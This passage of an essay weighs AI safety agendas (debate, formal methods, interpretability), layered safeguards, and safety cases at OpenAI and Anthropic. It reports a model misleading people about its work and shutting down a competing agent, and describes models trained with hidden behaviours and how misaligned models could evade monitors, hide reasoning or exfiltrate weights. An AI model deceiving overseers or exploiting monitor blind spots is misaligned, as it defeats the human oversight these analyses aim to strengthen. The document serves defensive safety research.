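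The honest debater knows there is an error but can't point to it. If it challenges a range at random, it will probably pick a true assertion and lose. In this example it could present the quick test instead. In a dispute about whether a research plan is safe, it might have only good grounds for suspicion. The judge can't solve the problem by rejecting every argument that an opponent calls flawed, because the dishonest side could then defeat any long and correct argument by calling it flawed.

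Theorists have tried two kinds of repair. In the first, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues, whose 2023 results Dung and Mai cite in favour of debate, limit debate to questions that an honest debater can argue in full with a reasonable amount of computing. The honest debater can then win even if its opponent has vastly more computing power. This leaves out conclusions that a model reaches by something like intuition and can't break down into steps.

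The other repair is prover-estimator debate, in which the estimator challenges the prover by giving probabilities instead of pointing to a flaw. Suppose the prover offers 100 subclaims that must all be true, and the estimator gives each a 99% chance. If the chances are independent, the argument has only a 37% chance of being right (0.99¹⁰⁰). A prover that doesn't know where the flaw is will struggle to show that any one estimate is badly wrong.

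The same arithmetic shows why the repair is incomplete. If the estimate for each subclaim had been 99.9% instead, the argument would have had a 90% chance of being correct. Hardly anyone could judge which estimate was better for a single subclaim, yet the verdict depends on that judgment, so the protocol returns no answer on arguments like this one.

Under the original rules, debate fails on questions that invite obfuscated arguments, whether it is treated as a safety layer or as a rival bet. With the repairs, whether it fails depends on how many important questions it leaves unanswered. If the protocol reliably answered 30% of them, a project looking for one method to oversee everything would have to reject it. A project with layers could use it for that 30% and send the rest to people or other checks, provided that it treated a missing answer as a warning rather than a pass. Nobody has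 yet measured the share for the kind of research debate is meant to oversee.

### A correct proof of an incomplete rule

A formal method can do exactly what its designers promised and still let harm through. Suppose a company proves that its AI assistant never emails a customer's record to anyone outside the company. In mathematical form, the rule might be:

*For every email m and every customer record r: if m contains r, then every recipient of m belongs to the company.*

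A checker confirms the proof. The assistant then pastes 10,000 records into a calendar invitation and sends it to an outside supplier. The proof remains correct because an invitation is not an email under the company's definitions. Even if the engineers extend the rule to invitations, the assistant could still put the records on a public web page. Dung and Mai argue more generally that even a mathematical guarantee of safety can allow catastrophe if the formal definition of safety is too narrow.

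The proof gave engineers the guarantee about email that they asked for. But it cannot ensure safety alone, so anyone who bet on it as the only safeguard has lost. It may still be an excellent layer, since it completely closes one route that an ordinary filter would close only most of the time. It would become harmful if the company relied on it as a reason to switch off its other checks on outgoing data.

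A useful test would be to ask a team of attackers to cause the harm without breaking the written rule. If they keep finding new ways to do so after each revision, the engineers probably can't state what they want, and better proof software won't help. If the attackers run out of ideas after two or three revisions, the rule is probably worth relying on for that job, though an AI more inventive than the attackers could find a way they missed.

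### Stopping a bet

A rival bet needs a milestone and a deadline, agreed before the results are known. The detector of sabotaged reports, for example, might have until the end of June to catch 80 of 100 sabotaged reports that the team has never seen, while wrongly flagging no more than 5 of 100 honest ones. It should also have to beat the best simple alternative, such as a language model that just reads the reports. This comparison matters because several results with sparse autoencoders looked good only until somebody tried a stronger method.

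Google DeepMind's interpretability team now gives researchers a limited period, ideally two weeks, to follow their curiosity in exploratory work. They then look for an objective task on which to check their findings, and if they can't think of one, they move on. The team adopted this rule after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had judged them largely by how accurately they reproduced a model's activity with few latents. The scores improved, but nobody knew what score would make the tool useful. The team thinks it would have learned much faster from practical tasks.

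A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for how they will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to supply one. This is a fair objection to giving every researcher a two-week deadline. It is a weaker objection to setting a stopping date for an agenda that takes a fifth of the budget, because other agendas could use the money. A project could set milestones for everything except a small basic research fund.

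Even sensible deadlines will sometimes end good work. If a sound agenda has a 20% chance of reaching its milestone each year, a three-year limit will cut it off too early about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). More often, though, a contest between agendas goes wrong by discarding a method that would have been valuable in combination with others. An experiment on hidden behaviour in AI models measured an example of this.

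In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. When the investigator used ordinary chat, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of attempts. In other attempts it could also read transcripts from Petri, an automated tool that stages long conversations with the model. Its success rate was then only 30.9%, so a manager comparing these averages would drop Petri.

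But each set-up was better at finding a different behaviour. With Petri, the investigator identified models that defer too readily to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 without it. The investigator identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 attempts with Petri and 60 without. Running both audits separately on these two behaviours would have succeeded in at least 101 of 128 cases, compared with 78 for the audit with Petri alone and 77 for the one without.

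### Removing a layer

The right way to test a layer is to remove it and measure how many more dangers get through. Testers plant a set of dangers, run all the safeguards, and count the misses, then switch off one safeguard and repeat the test. If the full stack misses 20 dangers in 1,000 and the stack without the detector misses 50, the detector prevents 30 misses. Machine-learning researchers call this an ablation. Testers should run it in a closed test environment, where the dangers that get through can't cause real harm.

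Without such tests, a layered project tends to keep useless methods, because almost any method might catch something one day and no one wants to have cancelled the safeguard that would have prevented a disaster. An older essay, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argued that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. Sonnet 4.5 looks like a counterexample, but much of the work on sparse autoencoders supports the essay, so it makes more sense to test each use of interpretability than to argue about the whole agenda.

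Layers that catch nothing new also add false alarms. If ten layers each wrongly flag 2% of harmless work, independently of one another, staff have to review about 18% of that work. Dropping five layers that catch nothing new would cut this to about 10%.

Adding a layer can make things worse. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, the investigator's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3% when they added a tool that showed how the model would answer if steered towards honesty, even though the investigator kept its ordinary chat access. They found that investigators can underuse a tool, mistake noise for evidence, or see good evidence and draw no conclusion from it. A removal test captures these failures because it measures the tool together with whoever acts on it. The best addition, a helper model that wrote many varied openings for the target model to continue, raised the rate to 58.0% without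 looking inside the target.

A removal test can mislead in several ways:

- **Two layers may cover for each other.** If two detectors both catch the same 50 dangers and nothing else does, removing either one changes nothing. A manager who therefore removed both would let all 50 through. The project should remove one layer at a time and test again after each removal.
- **The sample may be too small.** If a layer adds nothing on 300 planted dangers, the project can be about 95% confident that it adds less than 1%. For a cheap layer and a catastrophic danger, 1% could be well worth having.
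- **A layer may deter.** A burglar alarm can catch nobody because burglars avoid the house. If a model knows about a monitor, replaying old records without the monitor won't show how the model would have behaved in its absence.

Which dangers researchers plant in a test model matters most. Interpretability tools do well on models narrowly trained to hide something. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this is because the hidden concept shows up in the model's internal activity even though the prompt doesn't mention it. The cause of natural misbehaviour is usually in the prompt, so the tools add little. Sheshadri and colleagues found that interpretability tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, under the milder of two kinds of training against confession. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example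 conversations.

Test models can also favour the methods that compete with interpretability. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent tried to identify biases that researchers had planted in medical models. Without interpretability tools, the agent did much better on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (the correlation was 0.79). On such models, there is less left for interpretability to find. A project should therefore repeat its removal tests on models that differ in how they learned to misbehave and in how much they reveal, and be wary of cutting a layer based on one set of models.

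### Methods in reserve

A project can stop using a method and still keep it in reserve, as Dung and Mai propose for training methods that make AI systems less likely to resist being shut down. They have in mind POST agents, a design by the philosopher Elliott Thornley and colleagues. It is not yet clear whether today's training will lead to serious resistance, so a developer might reasonably choose not to pay for changes to its training now.

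A method is worth keeping in reserve if a rival outperformed it under present conditions but the two depend on different assumptions. The same is true of a safety layer that adds nothing today because another layer is working well. For example, a detector may duplicate checks on models' written reasoning while that reasoning is still informative.

A method held in reserve has to stay usable. The Manhattan Project could revive a discarded separation method only because someone else had kept working on it. A small team might apply a reserve alignment technique to a current model once a year and record how long the work took. If the team needed nine months to get it running, the technique would be no real reserve for an emergency.

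The project should also write down what would make it resume work on the method. Smith and colleagues said they could imagine returning to sparse autoencoders if researchers made significant progress on the core problems or found an especially important use for them. A stricter condition would name a task and the score the method must reach on it. Without one, a project could say a method is in "reserve" when it has really been cancelled, or keep funding a favourite that has failed every test.

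## What does each framing put into a safety case?

If a project kept only the agenda that won a contest, its safety case for using the system has to rest on that agenda, and one false step in the argument can invalidate the whole case. A project that kept several agendas can offer separate lines of argument for the same claim, which engineers call argument legs, and hope that one will hold if another fails. Researchers who study safety-critical software have found that a second leg can add much less than people expect.

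### A safety case built on debate

Buhl and colleagues wrote the first detailed sketch of a safety case that relies on a model's own trustworthiness. Earlier sketches relied on the model being unable to do serious harm, or on controls that would stop it. The top claim in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, which is based on debate, is that an AI research agent, used inside the company that built it, will not cause unacceptable outcomes.

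The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question about AI research, leave it running for perhaps 12 hours, and receive something like a research paper that would have taken a person one or two weeks. They then reset the data centre. A second copy of the model talks to developers directly but can't run code, and needs a similar safety case of its own.

The top claim follows only if four others are true:

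| Claim | Evidence it needs | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has made the agent about as good at debate as it can be | Proof that realistic training can find such players, and exploration guarantees | A way to get exploration guarantees |
| An agent that debates this well answers correctly nearly all the time | Proof that debate matches a full examination of the arguments, and tests of the judges | Evidence of stable verdicts, and a remedy for judges' systematic mistakes |
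| Its error rate stays low while people use it | Debate training that continues on its real work | A method for settings where a few errors could be disastrous |
| Errors at that rate can't add up to an unacceptable outcome | An estimate of how many bad actions serious sabotage would take | Defences against slow, subtle sabotage |

People can't support the second claim just by marking the agent's answers, because debate is for questions whose answers they can't check. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process that would lay out every argument and counterargument and put each line to a judge. They expect this process to produce true answers, though it would be far too impractical to run. A real debate follows only one line of argument, but if both sides play well, its result is evidence of how the full process would end, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence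 about which moves were best.

Even the full process could go wrong if a debater uses "tested" to mean "run once" in one small claim and "checked on new data" in another, because a judge who sees only one of the claims would not notice. Some debate protocols use cross-examination to punish such inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate does not. Random mistakes by judges should average out over training, so the main danger is a mistake that most judges share.

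Buhl and colleagues also have no evidence yet for the sketch's assumption that small changes in probabilities don't change the verdict. They call it "mostly a hunch" that exploration hacking is the main obstacle that could stop training from reaching the best play.

### How one false claim breaks the case

Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions in a run, and effective sabotage would need at least 20 bad ones. If the agent errs 0.1% of the time, developers should expect two errors per run. If errors occur at random, the chance of 20 or more is less than one in a trillion. If the true error rate is 1%, they should expect 20 errors, and the chance of at least 20 is about 53%. A mistake in the second claim can therefore invalidate the fourth, even if the data centre's security is unchanged.

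A misaligned agent would not make its errors at random. An average error rate of 0.1% could mean 20 bad actions in one run out of ten and none in the other nine. Buhl and colleagues try to guard against this by training the agent throughout its use and resetting the data centre between runs. They also assume that each error does as much harm as it could. But they recognise that copies of the same model might coordinate without exchanging messages.

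When a safety case needs all of its claims to be true, the doubts about each one add up. If a reviewer has 5% doubt about each of the four claims, and the doubts are independent, the chance that at least one claim is false is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. In the worst case, where no two claims can be false together, it is 20%. To be sure this chance is no more than 1%, the reviewer can have at most 0.25% doubt about each claim.

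The debate safety case also depends on good data centre security and on exploration guarantees, and the guarantees will probably have to come from interpretability. If so, interpretability is part of the debate argument rather than independent support for safety. A manager who cancelled interpretability research because debate had done better might therefore remove a premise that the debate case needs.

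Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong case of this kind with current techniques. They suggest combining debate with evidence from honeypots, which are tests that give a model a tempting chance to misbehave, and with arguments based on a model's internals. Several independent arguments might make a decent case even if each has flaws.

### What a second leg adds

Littlewood and Wright (2007) express this hope mathematically in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*. They treat a leg as a set of assumptions, some evidence, and the reasoning that leads from them to a claim. Confidence is the probability an expert assigns to the claim, and doubt is one minus that probability.

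Their example is a safety system that must fail on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. For one leg of the argument, engineers run the system many times and see no failures. This evidence depends on the test oracle, which decides whether each result was right. For the other leg, they prove that the software meets its specification. A British defence standard had suggested this pair. In one reasonably plausible case, adding the proof cut the doubt left by the tests by two-thirds.

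A third is a useful reduction, though smaller than people might hope. Littlewood and Wright warn against multiplying the doubts to conclude that two legs with 10% doubt each leave only 1% together, because doubts about different legs are often related. For example, engineers who have misunderstood what the system should do may write the same mistake into both the specification and the oracle.

Suppose that 5 of the 10 percentage points of doubt in each leg come from one shared assumption. As with safety layers that share a cause of failure, we first need the chance that each leg fails when the shared assumption is true, which is 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.0526. The chance that both legs fail is:

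0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526² = 0.0526

The two legs together leave about 5.3% doubt instead of 1%. (The system might still be safe if both arguments failed, but nobody would have shown that it was.) A third leg that used the same assumption would reduce this only to 5.0%. If the team instead checked the assumption until it contributed only one percentage point of doubt, the original two legs would leave about 1.3%.

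An alignment project might argue that a model is honest because debate training rewarded honesty and because a probe found no sign of deception. If the same people judged the debates and labelled the probe's examples, their shared blind spots would weaken both arguments. The project would probably gain more from a second group of judges than from another probe.

### When a successful proof lowers confidence

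Littlewood and Wright also found that an entirely favourable second leg can leave an expert less confident than the first leg did alone. An invented example shows how this can happen.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 systems, 800 are safe and 200 are unsafe. In each group, one system in ten has a flawed specification that leaves out the difficult requirements. Each system's test oracle comes from its specification, so it has the same flaw. All the safe systems pass their tests. The only unsafe systems that pass are the 20 with flawed oracles.

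The engineers then try to prove that each system meets its specification. When the specification is sound, the proof is hard, and it succeeds for 30% of the safe systems and none of the unsafe ones. When the specification is flawed, the proof always succeeds because there is so little to prove. The last row of the table shows what would happen if separate people had written the oracle, so that its flaws were just as common but unrelated to those in the specification.

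| Evidence | Safe systems | Unsafe systems | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Tests passed | 800 | 20 | 2.4% |
| Tests and proof, shared flaw | 296 | 20 | 6.3% |
| Tests and proof, separate flaws | 296 | 2 | 0.7% |

With a shared flaw, the successful proof raises the doubt from 2.4% to 6.3%, because it suggests that the specification was too easy, which makes the tests less trustworthy too. With separate flaws, the same proof lowers the doubt to 0.7%. In general, evidence lowers confidence in a claim if, given what we already know, that evidence is more likely when the claim is false than when it is true.

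Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts would have this problem when judging real systems. The worry seems reasonable for AI projects, since language models now help write both specifications and tests. If one model drafts both and the proof goes through surprisingly fast, a reviewer should reread the specification before relying on the proof.

### A fallible safeguard beside one that may be perfect

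Multiplying failure rates is usually a mistake, but Littlewood and Rushby found a case where engineers can safely multiply two numbers. Their idea came from the safety assessment of the Sizewell B reactor. The reactor's main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The backup was a much simpler hard-wired system, and either system could shut the reactor down.

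Let A be the complicated channel and B the simple one. Engineers estimate *p*A, the chance that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and *p*B, the chance that B is imperfect. A perfect channel will never fail in a way that matters, however long people use it.

1. The whole system fails on a demand only if A and B both fail on it.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect. The chance of system failure is therefore no greater than the chance that A fails *and* B is imperfect.
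3. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about B that does not vary from one demand to the next. If we already know *p*A, learning that B is imperfect tells us nothing more about whether A will fail on a random demand, so we can multiply.

**P(system fails) ≤ *p*A × *p*B**

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the system fails on at most one in 100,000 demands (0.001 × 0.01). Engineers would need about 460,000 tests without a failure to have 99% confidence in that figure from testing alone.

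Multiplying two ordinary failure rates would not work, because the demands that make A fail are often hard for B as well. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem with a bound that holds even if an imperfect B fails every time A does.

The derivation assumes that we know both numbers, but a real assessor is unsure of them. Suppose the assessor thinks the same team built both channels and was equally likely to have been careful or careless. A careful team would give *p*A = 0.0002 and *p*B = 0.002, while a careless one would give 0.0018 and 0.018. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of the products is 0.0000164, which is 64% higher than before. The bound rises much further, to about 0.00011 or eleven times the original, if there is one chance in 10,000 that everyone has misunderstood the danger and both channels would always miss it. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under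 plausible assumptions, assessors can allow for such dependence by estimating just three quantities.

Either channel must also be able to put the system into a safe state. This is easy for a research agent, because its developers can stop it at almost any moment. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI built its central control to block every request to a model while the control itself is down. An AI that is balancing an electricity grid can't just stop, so it needs a backup controller, which the engineers also have to justify.

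Suppose a developer wants to prevent a model from sending its own weights out of the developer's network. Channel A is a classifier that reads the model's internal activity and misses one attempt in 1,000. Channel B is a small, formally verified gate that limits what can leave the network. The developer can claim the one-in-100,000 bound only if it is 99% sure that no theft could get past a working gate. A proof can remove nearly all the doubt about the gate's code, but *p*B also includes the chance that the written rule leaves a way around the gate. Claiming 99% confidence might be reasonable for a gate with a very strict limit, but it would be absurd for a program meant to block everything harmful.

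A model working against its developers also doesn't choose its attempts at random. It may find the ones that the classifier always misses, in which case *p*A is effectively 1 and the bound rises to 1%. The gate is as valuable as before, but that 1% is now the chance that the gate has any gap, and a model that found one could use it repeatedly.

Of the three agendas, only formal methods can realistically supply channel B, because debate and interpretability produce methods with error rates. A narrow safeguard that may be perfect can make a stack safer than a broad, imperfect one can. This is a good reason to keep a formal methods team, even though it would lose any contest judged on how many kinds of danger each agenda covers.

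### Several safeguards or several arguments

Having two safeguards is different from having two arguments about one safeguard, though the two are easy to confuse. A verified gate with a proof and a clean test record has two arguments behind it but is only one safeguard. If a technician disconnects it for maintenance, both arguments remain correct but the weights are unprotected. Conversely, a company might have two safeguards, a gate and a classifier, but justify both with a single exercise in which testers tried to break in. If the testers were not very good, the company has no sound argument for either safeguard.

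An interpretability probe supplies evidence about a model if auditors run it before release and report that they found no deception. It can also be a safeguard if it runs while the model works and can stop a dangerous action. If a developer uses the same probe for both purposes, a blind spot in it would weaken the safety argument as well as the protection.

A second safeguard makes harm less likely, whereas a second argument for safety changes how sure people can be but leaves the system itself as dangerous as before. The argument reduces risk only if a bad result would have led the developer to hold back or repair the system. Reviewers should therefore ask what the developer would have done if the evidence had been unfavorable.

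### OpenAI's case for continuing to train

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) connect safety cases with the decision to deploy a system. The guidelines OpenAI published on 28 September 2026 apply the idea earlier, to the decision to continue a reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The guidelines do not cover the use of a finished model inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

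Several of the recommendations protect the evidence as well as the public. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for acceptable reasoning may learn to hide the rest from monitors. Developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, set a level at which the run cannot go ahead, and keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. These rules make it less likely that training or a misbehaving agent will spoil several sources of evidence at once, which matters more to a layered case than adding another source.

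According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the guidelines also say that each reviewer should be able to veto a run, and the reviewers would include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. If three reviewers each noticed half of all flawed cases, independently of one another, one flawed case in eight would get past all three. But they would all be reading the same document, and if it left out the crucial fact, three reviewers might be no more likely than one to notice the flaw.

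OpenAI wants the executives in charge of a run to answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take safety seriously, but also potentially one to prefer a document that looks complete. Outside reviewers are a useful check because their careers do not depend on the run.

OpenAI reviews its combined protections at each stage, which is the right approach for a company that uses layers. The review concerns whether the layers could fail together, which good results for each layer do not settle. OpenAI explained in November that its Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The Insider reports that every research task in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case.

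Four outside organisations have also agreed to examine parts of the evidence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will look inside models during training. METR, which evaluates AI systems, will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

The fourth organisation, Apollo Research, will check whether models could secretly work against their developers. Its team of six will spend four months on four claims, which thezvi lists in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

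- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- People could detect the reasoning behind it.

The second and third claims depend heavily on the last, which is about detection. If that claim is false, a model could have planned subversion during the tests and at work without anyone noticing. The first claim depends on it less, because assessors can inspect the training rewards without relying on what the model reveals. Apollo should therefore put a large share of its effort into the claim about detection, and should not treat clean results on the other three as outweighing a doubtful result on that one.

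### How Anthropic combines its evidence

Anthropic publishes periodic risk assessments of its models. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), put the risk that misaligned AI actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In experiments, its Mythos 5 model had misled people about the quality of its work and shut down a competing agent.

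Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) organises the misalignment argument by the kind of misalignment, not by research agenda. It covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. The essay *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains how the pieces fit together. Anthropic considers eight routes to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or planting hidden weaknesses in code. It then adds up the risk from three kinds of misalignment that could arise by accident:

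| Kind of misalignment | Why Anthropic thinks the danger is limited | Would safeguards prevent catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | It exists, but the expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | It is very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and present only in some situations | The expected harm is low | Likely |

Each row is a small layered safety case, because catastrophe requires both a dangerous model and safeguards that fail to stop it. The risks from the rows add up, so strong evidence in one row cannot make up for a serious gap in another. For example, a model with no general tendency to commit sabotage might still do it whenever it sees a particular kind of file.

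Anthropic supports the second row with four arguments. Its earlier models have not shown severe, widespread misalignment. When it deliberately trained models to be misaligned, their misalignment was not subtle. Its training processes seem unlikely to produce severe misalignment without Anthropic noticing, and its alignment tests did not find any. Anthropic rates severe misalignment as "unlikely" based on the first and last arguments and "somewhat unlikely" based on the other two, then concludes that all four together make it "very unlikely". Whether they justify that stronger rating depends on how independent the arguments are.

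They share at least one important assumption. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight people use to evaluate and control them. If that is false, a clean history and clean tests are much weaker evidence. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* calls this the most important claim in the report, because so many of the other claims rely on treating a lack of evidence for misalignment as evidence against it. Its assessment of the second row, that the argument about deliberately misaligned models is weak by itself but the four arguments are more convincing together, is fair.

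The estimated risk can depend heavily on Anthropic's claim that models lack strong covert capabilities. To use invented numbers, suppose that if the claim is true, there is a 1% chance of severe hidden misalignment and a 30% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it, for a combined risk of 0.3%. If the claim is false, suppose the chances are 20% and 90%, for a combined risk of 18%. A reviewer with 5% doubt about the claim should then put the overall risk at 0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 18%, or about 1.2%. About three quarters of that comes from the 5% chance that the claim is false.

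The argument that safeguards would work also has several steps. For reversible harm, Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would probably make many attempts, many of them where monitors are watching, and that staff would detect at least one and be able to respond. If staff have an independent 40% chance of catching each attempt, they have a 99.4% chance of catching at least one of ten. But if the model has found a blind spot and always uses it, ten attempts may be no easier to catch than one. A single success could be enough to cause irreversible harm, so Anthropic sensibly treats the routes to such harm separately.

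The outside review of the August report was limited. When METR assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it had received an unredacted report and other materials, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). For the August report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR kept its conclusions. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

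Anthropic also asked Claude to review the assessment. Claude may well find mistakes that people miss, but it is a poor independent check on whether Claude models can hide things. If the claim about covert capabilities were false, the review might also be untrustworthy.

The two companies' approaches could complement each other. OpenAI wants a decision before each training run continues, which gives reviewers a chance to stop a specific run. Anthropic's report shows more openly how its claims combine, so an outsider can see which other claims a doubt about one would affect. But new reports come only every three to six months, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and a model can change a good deal in that time. A unified project should require an explicit argument like Anthropic's for each decision in OpenAI's process.

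### What a reviewer should ask

If a safety case rests on the winner of a contest, the reviewer should first find out how the project chose it. If five methods each really catch 80% of dangers, and testers try each on a separate set of 100, the best will score about 85% on average by luck alone. Quoting that score in the safety case would overstate the protection, so the project should test the winner again on fresh dangers and use only that result. The reviewer should also ask what the winning method took from the agendas that lost, and whether anyone will still supply it.

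The reviewer can then suppose that each claim is false, one at a time. In the debate case, the reviewer soon reaches the exploration guarantees, without which nobody can tell whether the agent debated as well as it could. If a project has no second argument, its developers should have a plan in case the guarantees fail, however confident they are that this won't happen. They could, for example, keep the agent in a more restricted setting or not use it.

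With a layered case, the reviewer should test whether it survives the loss of an assumption, rather than the loss of a single leg. Most teams will have checked that the case survives without one leg, but fewer will have listed the assumptions beneath every leg and removed the most common one. For example, the reviewer might remove "we would notice if the model were hiding something" and see what still supports the top claim. Behavioural tests, audits and monitoring records would all count for less. A verified gate, a data centre with no outside connection and limits on what the model may do would count for about as much as before. If the project has nothing of that kind, all its legs may depend on the model being unable to deceive the team.
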